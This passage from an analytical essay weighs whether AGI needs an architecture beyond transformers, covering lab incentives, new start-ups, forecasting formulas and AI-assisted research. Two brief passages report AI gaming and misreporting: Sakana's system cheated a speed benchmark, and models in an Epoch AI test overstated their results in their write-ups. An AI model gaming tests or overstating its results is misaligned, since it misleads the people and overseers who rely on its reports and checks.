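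In June 2026, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, from Google. Google had reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in the deal that brought him back less than two years earlier. Chen announced that Shazeer would lead architecture research, according to 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* notes that neither company has said precisely what he will work on beyond new architectures. He could spend his time making transformers more efficient, as he has done before. Still, putting such an expensive researcher in charge of architecture research suggests that OpenAI is not avoiding the subject.

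In a talk in early 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I bet there is another new architecture to find", and that it would be as big a gain over transformers as transformers had been over LSTMs. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, took this as an admission that scaling would not lead to AGI. According to a reader's comment on Marcus's post, Altman was answering a question about which underrated field might suddenly take off, and he added that models were finally smart enough to help find the new design. Marcus's title goes further than Altman did, because Altman can consistently believe that a better architecture exists and that transformers would reach AGI without it.

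Google has published Titans and Hope, the designs whose memories keep changing as they read, and in 2025 it demonstrated a text diffusion version of Gemini. Publishing a design costs much less than building a flagship model around it, so this work shows that Google explores alternatives, but not that it would switch to one.

The reported change to GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence because Astra is OpenAI's most important product. If part of it is a looped transformer, OpenAI changed the model's architecture within months of Tworek's complaint that labs had become too conservative to make such changes. The reported change was modest and kept attention. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning readable, which is a reason unrelated to profit for holding back a new architecture.

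### When waiting makes sense

A lab may have good reasons not to pursue a new architecture. Suppose a full-scale test costs $500 million, the design has a 5% chance of working, and it would be worth $20 billion to whoever had it first. The expected payoff is $1 billion, so the lab should run the test. But suppose a start-up will test the same design anyway, and the lab could copy it and still earn $12 billion. Going first then adds only $8 billion if the design works, or $400 million on average, which is less than the test costs, so the lab should not run it.

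These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. The easier a design is to copy, the less a lab gains by finding it. If every lab waits for another to test a design and no start-up can afford to, nobody runs the test, although it would be worth its cost. The field would then explore too little even though each lab was acting sensibly.

Tworek argues that coding agents have recently made it much cheaper to try new architectures. If he is right, labs that waited until 2026 to try them saved a good deal of money. Meanwhile, the transformers they were scaling went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to solving it.

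An innovator's dilemma and a sensible decision to wait look the same while the old design keeps improving. They should look different once a new one shows promise:

| Situation | Innovator's dilemma | Sensible waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A new design does well in small tests | The lab refuses a larger test because it would delay a release | The lab pays for a larger test and stops if the advantage disappears |
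| Managers reject a design | They point out that current customers have not asked for it | They have results at several sizes that predict it will fall behind |
| The design first succeeds in a cheaper or worse product | The lab leaves that market to others | The lab enters the market or buys a company in it |
| A rival proves that the design works at scale | The lab takes years to respond | The lab responds within months |

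OpenAI's support for reasoning models and its reported use of looping fit the right-hand column. Google's handling of chatbots before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 fits the left-hand column. The disagreement over continual learning could fit either, depending on what results Tworek had to show and what Pachocki thought of them. The most telling case would be how the labs react to a design without attention that succeeds at scale, but nobody has observed this yet.

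For now, the evidence supports a weaker version of the incentive claim. Large labs probably put too little effort into ideas that would take years, involve several teams and make the next release worse. There is little evidence that they avoid new architectures as such, or would reject one that made their models better or cheaper within a release or two.

### The new labs

If the large labs leave good ideas unexplored, new companies have an opportunity. Core Automation says it is developing architectures that scale better than transformers and learning methods that go beyond today's training, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Tworek thinks a new lab that simply trained transformers to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic would lose. He wants to build a model that learns while people use it. He also wants small teams in which people supply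 the ideas and AI agents run the experiments, because he finds that agents follow clear instructions very well but generate poor ideas.

Sacra's *Core Automation* reports that the company raised its first $100 million at a $1 billion valuation, from investors including Nvidia. By May 2026 it was discussing a new round at a valuation of about $4 billion. In August, Axios (2026) found a regulatory filing in which Core Automation sought up to $500 million, and reported that the company had attracted researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

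| Company | Funding | What it is looking for |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | About $3 billion by late 2025 | A system that generalises and learns more like a person; its method is secret |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion in March 2026 | World models that predict abstract descriptions |
| Core Automation | $100 million, and seeking up to $500 million more | New architectures, and models that learn in use |
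| Sakana AI | About $135 million in its November 2025 round | Many approaches, including networks inspired by biology |

The funding listed in the table as already raised totals about $4.2 billion, less than OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 alone. Sutskever has argued that the comparison exaggerates the difference, because large companies use so much of their compute to serve customers and build products. He also points out that the original transformer needed very little compute.

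He is probably right that a small company can invent an architecture, but proving that it is worth adopting is harder. A company with $100 million could easily discard a design whose advantage appears only at large scale, or keep one that works only in small models. SSI and AMI are better able to run large tests, though they are still far behind the frontier labs.

None of the four new labs appears to have released a system that rivals the frontier models at general work, so they have not yet supplied evidence for either claim. It would be unfair to call two years without a product a failure, since ChatGPT came out five years after the translation paper that introduced transformers.

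They also have strong incentives to announce a breakthrough before they have one. Core Automation sought a valuation four times its first one within months, and investors in such a company are paying mostly for the chance of a discovery. In February 2025, for example, Sakana announced a system that it said made AI software run 10 to 100 times faster. Other programmers soon found that some of the code was slower than before, and Sakana admitted that its system had found a way to cheat the test. Similarly, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's two-part design was much advertised but turned out to contribute little.

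Frontier labs have the opposite incentive, to play down any approach they are not pursuing. An outsider's best option is to ignore both sides' claims and wait for an independent matched comparison.

### Could the large labs copy a breakthrough?

If a new lab did succeed, the large ones could catch up by reading its paper or, if it didn't publish one, by working out the method themselves. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining its training method, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and described how it had trained it. An architecture may be even easier to copy than a training method, because a few equations can describe it.

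Frontier labs could also hire the inventors. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, it hired SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross. In June 2026 Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, the start-up where Ashish Vaswani, first author of the transformer paper, worked. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes this as the expected consolidation of start-ups, and says that top researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, as well as technical knowledge that papers and code don't contain. Salant described this strategy of buying the results of other people's research.

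Hiring has limits. Google reportedly paid billions to get Shazeer back and lost him within two years. In Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026), Tworek doubts that star researchers have the same impact after they change companies, because he thinks a lab's culture matters more than any individual. He argues that the first company to have an idea can build a lasting lead even when the idea spreads, as OpenAI did with large transformers and then with reinforcement learning. Both leads shrank, however, and Tworek himself says that Google caught up, which he blames on OpenAI's mistakes.

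A model that learned from its users might be harder for rivals to match. They could copy its architecture in a few months but would lack what the original had learned, and it would learn more with every month of use. The advantage would go to whoever had the most users doing the most varied work. A start-up would have to win those users before the large labs copied its design, because after that the labs' models would have far more people to learn from.

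## 2025–2026: what a missing architecture would do to forecasts

If transformers fall short and the large labs are slow to look elsewhere, the effect on AGI forecasts depends on what the missing architecture would add. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly growth from cheaper hardware (1.5-fold), higher spending (2.5-fold) and more efficient algorithms (threefold), then round down. At that rate, a design with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 equals about one year of progress, and a gain of 100 equals about two. If transformers could reach AGI inefficiently, the lack of a better design would delay it by roughly that long.

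If transformers lack an ability that AGI requires, no amount of compute will make up for it. When AGI arrives then depends on how soon someone invents the missing architecture and how long it takes to scale up. This case is as likely as the claim that AGI needs a new architecture, and labs' incentives to build one mainly affect how soon it is invented.

### What researchers expect

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is the best-known survey figure on whether current methods are enough. Of the 475 participants, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Participants chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% is probably a share of a smaller, self-selected group.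 For example, just over 55% answered on reasoning and 31% on AI with a physical body.

The headline of The Decoder's press report, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, but the question researchers answered covered all current approaches, including those that have nothing to do with language. Someone who expected AGI to come from a transformer trained in a new way could also have answered "unlikely". The result shows that many researchers doubted scaling alone would produce AGI, which is a weaker claim than that AGI needs a new architecture.

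The answers are also old for this field, because the panel behind the study worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. In the same survey, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they work with explicit rules and logic. Reasoning models have since found original proofs of famous conjectures, so the 61.8% now look too confident, although symbolic software checked several of these proofs. Some forecasters who gave AI little chance of helping with a hard mathematical problem had likewise argued that AI would first need an entirely new architecture.

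The 76% is a share of respondents, not the probability that current methods will fail. If those respondents gave current methods a 20% chance of success and everyone else gave them 70%, the average would be 0.76 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.7, or 32%. The survey did not ask for these probabilities, so its result is compatible with a wide range of averages.

Surveys that ask when AGI will arrive don't separate beliefs about architecture from beliefs about everything else that might speed it up or delay it. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart, and that rewording the same question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that volunteers in a 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better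 than humans at every cognitive task. Their forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were about right, though they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. That record is a reason to take them seriously, but one year of benchmark scores is a weak test of a forecast for 2030.

Prominent individuals expect AGI sooner, but they define it differently. Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). In October, Kanchwala reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis's standard includes the creativity of great scientists, while Legg's minimal AGI only has to match a typical person. Legg also co-wrote "From AGI to ASI", which allows that progress under the current approach may reach its limits by the end of the decade.

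François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, had long argued that language models were a distraction from AGI. But in September 2026 he said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he moved his AGI forecast earlier after Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, though it does not give a year.

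Jerry Tworek's forecast concerns AI research, not AGI. He said in the interview that human researchers would play an important part for at least two more years. The headline of 许's article presents that minimum as a deadline. Tworek also said that no current model understood the subject as deeply as a person who had spent ten years on it.

### How much time would a new paradigm take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander argues that needing a new architecture would not guarantee that AGI is far off. He treats the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks near the root and today's chatbots on a recent branch. He thinks AGI will almost certainly use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. The sceptics' disagreement is therefore mostly about the later branches, and he asks how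 long the next advance as large as the transformer might take.

His answer uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Suppose that today is a random moment in the interval between the transformer and the next comparable advance. Let t₀ be the number of years since the transformer. The advance will arrive within t more years only if at least t₀/(t₀ + t) of the interval has already passed. If every fraction is equally likely, the probability is one minus that amount:

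P(arrival within t) = t/(t₀ + t)

With t₀ = 9, the chance is 25% (3/12) within three years and 50% (9/18) within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, t₀ is 16 and the chance reaches 25% in about five years. He concludes that even someone who is sure AGI needs another such advance should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. As he points out, people who think language models are enough expect AGI in about the same time.

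The argument works against the claim that AGI is too distant to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. It is less convincing as a case that needing one would hardly change a forecast. The same formula gives a one-in-ten chance that the advance will take more than 81 years. Even the median of nine years, plus time for scaling up, would be a long delay for someone who otherwise expected AGI in three years.

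The result also depends heavily on which event starts the clock. The table applies the formula to five of the landmarks that Alexander lists:

| Starting event | Years since then | Chance of a comparable advance within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% |
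| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 5% | 14% |

If AGI needs a replacement for attention, 2017 is the natural year to start counting how long the field has gone without one. It is a worse choice if AGI needs lasting learning after release, as a reader argued in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. Developers already trained networks and then froze their weights before 2017, and the transformer did not change that. The count for a new way of learning should therefore start earlier, which lowers the estimated chance of a quick solution.

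Counting years also doesn't account for the number of researchers. Alexander expects advances to come sooner than the formula predicts because the field has grown so quickly and AI will soon contribute to its own research. If research effort doubles every three years, the next three years will contain slightly more effort than the past nine, and applying the formula to effort instead of time would give 53% instead of 25%. But if each advance is also harder to find than the last, some or all of this gain disappears. Alexander thinks the two effects usually cancel out, leaving advances about equally spaced.

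The next advance as important as the transformer might not supply what AGI lacks. If only one such advance in three would, a 25% chance of an advance within three years becomes a roughly 8% chance of one that AGI needs. The chance could be lower still if AGI needs two separate inventions. On the other hand, the necessary design may already exist in an overlooked paper and only need scaling up. Google did not take the transformer very seriously at first, as Sergey Brin later admitted, so a forecaster in 2018 could easily have thought the next big advance was still to come.

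### Is scaling up quick?

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander says that most of this time went into scaling up, and that a lab could now give a new design enormous computing power immediately. The growth in compute supports him. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, or about a thousandfold in five years, and a new design would not have to wait for that growth to happen again.

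Moonshot took nine months to go from Kimi Linear to K3, a version with 58 times as many weights. But both are hybrids that keep some full attention, and Moonshot could train K3 in much the usual way. MiniMax discovered its own hybrid's weakness in reasoning only at a larger scale. A model that kept learning after release would need new methods of testing and safety training as well as more compute. Two years therefore seems reasonable for a design that replaces one part of the network but optimistic for one that changes how the system learns.

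Alexander also accepts a version of the incentive claim. He expects the frontier labs to avoid risky new paradigms as long as scaling works. He predicts that if scaling stops working, there will be a few months of confusion while the labs try the proposals they already have, and then progress will continue from where it left off. He therefore recommends forecasting from current trends even if language models never reach AGI.

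This plan requires the labs to notice the problem, which may be difficult. A model's loss and benchmark scores could keep improving while the model made no progress on an ability that neither measures, such as getting better at a job over several months. The plan also requires someone to have developed the alternatives far enough for a lab to choose between them. If the labs have neglected that work and start-ups could not afford it, the confusion could last for years.

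### A worked forecast

An invented example shows how much each claim matters to a forecast of AGI within five years. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the current design, with ordinary refinements, is good enough. If it is, developers reach AGI in time with probability 0.7. If it isn't, someone must invent the missing design within three years, which leaves two years to scale it up. Alexander's formula gives a probability of 0.25 for the invention, and the example generously assumes that the scaling always succeeds. The total is:

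0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.42 + 0.10 = 0.52

Now suppose that reluctant labs halve the rate of invention throughout the three years. The probability that nothing arrives rises from 0.75 to its square root, 0.866, so the probability of an invention falls from 25% to 13.4%. The total becomes 47%. The table repeats the calculation for a forecaster who gives the current design only a 0.2 probability of being enough:

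| | Current design is enough: 0.6 | Current design is enough: 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI from the current design | 42% | 14% |
| AGI from a new design | 10% | 20% |
| Total | 52% | 34% |
| Total if labs halve the rate of invention | 47% | 25% |

The architecture claim affects the forecast more than the labs' incentives do. Lowering the probability that the current design is enough from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces the forecast by 18 percentage points. Reluctant labs reduce it by 5 points if that probability is 0.6 and by 9 points if it is 0.2. The incentives matter most to someone who already thinks transformers will probably fail, because they remove more than a quarter of that person's forecast. They would make no difference to someone who was sure that transformers are enough.

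Halving the rate is probably too severe, because others are also searching for new designs. If the frontier labs account for 80% of the search and do half as much as they should, the total rate falls by 40%. They also use the money and people they save to improve transformers. In the 0.6 case, this would cancel out the loss if it raised the chance of success with a sufficient design from 0.7 to 0.78. In the 0.2 case, no improvement could cancel out the loss, because the chance of success would have to be greater than 1. Concentrating on transformers can therefore bring AGI sooner if they probably work, and delay it if they probably don't.

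Chollet's 2024 estimate that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years assumes that transformers are not enough to reach it. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, returned to the remark in October, a month after Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected. The two claims are consistent if he believes other research would have been faster still. But if transformers turn out to be enough, OpenAI's decision to scale them probably brought AGI closer. Even if they fall short, nobody can observe what the field would have found without OpenAI.

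The forecast also depends on how long it takes to scale up a promising design into a finished model. If it took four years instead of two, the invention would have to come within one year, and the total would fall from 52% to 46%. If it took nine months, as it did for K3, the total would rise to about 55%. These changes are as large as the effect of reluctant labs, so a forecaster who worries about incentives should also estimate the time needed to scale up.

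The same reasoning can show what a published forecast implies about architecture. When Legg gave a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, about 13 months remained. The formula gives an 11% chance that a new invention would arrive in that time. Even if scaling up were instant and a sufficient design were certain to succeed by the deadline, his forecast would require at least a 60% chance that existing designs are enough for minimal AGI. Legg may not accept the formula, and he may know of unpublished designs at Google, but anyone who gives a high probability to AGI within a year or so is relying mainly on designs that already exist.

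### Could AI find the design?

If AI systems could do the research themselves, a missing architecture might cause only a short delay. In the example, doubling the rate of invention would raise the chance of an invention within three years from 25% to 44%. The total chance would rise from 52% to about 60% in the 0.6 case, and from 34% to 49% in the 0.2 case. If AI doubled the rate while reluctant labs halved it, the two effects would cancel out.

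Tworek thinks coding agents have made new architectures much faster to test, and could cut an experiment from a month to a day. A whole research project would speed up by much less. Suppose a project takes six months of coding and small experiments, followed by six months of choosing ideas, running large tests and interpreting the results. Making the first half 30 times as fast would shorten the project from 12 months to 6.2, so the lab could complete about twice as many projects. That could still roughly double the rate of invention if ideas are plentiful.

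But good ideas may be scarce, and Tworek himself finds that agents generate poor ones. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which would be a serious fault in a system that used its last report to choose its next experiment. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent one.

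Epoch AI's test concerned one training method, and a new architecture could be easier or harder to find. These models' success in mathematics shows that they can produce original ideas when a program can check every step. Architecture research can be checked too, since a lab can train a network and measure its performance. But results from a cheap test on a small network may not hold for a large one, and a reliable test may cost millions of dollars. AI would help most if it could predict from small experiments which designs would keep their advantage in large networks, something human researchers also do badly.

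Evidence from inside the labs is mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually good result from Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and investment. But the next month, The News International reported, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. These statements could both be true if AI's help offset a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred, or if it became important only recently. Neither statement separates architecture research from other work.

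For now, it seems reasonable to forecast a modest increase in the rate of invention, mainly because agents make it easier to build and test human ideas. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters reconsider long timelines if AI comes to automate more than half of AI research. But a large share of that automated work could be coding and routine experiments. A better sign that AI could find a missing architecture would be a model that repeatedly achieved most of the gain from recent human inventions it had never seen.
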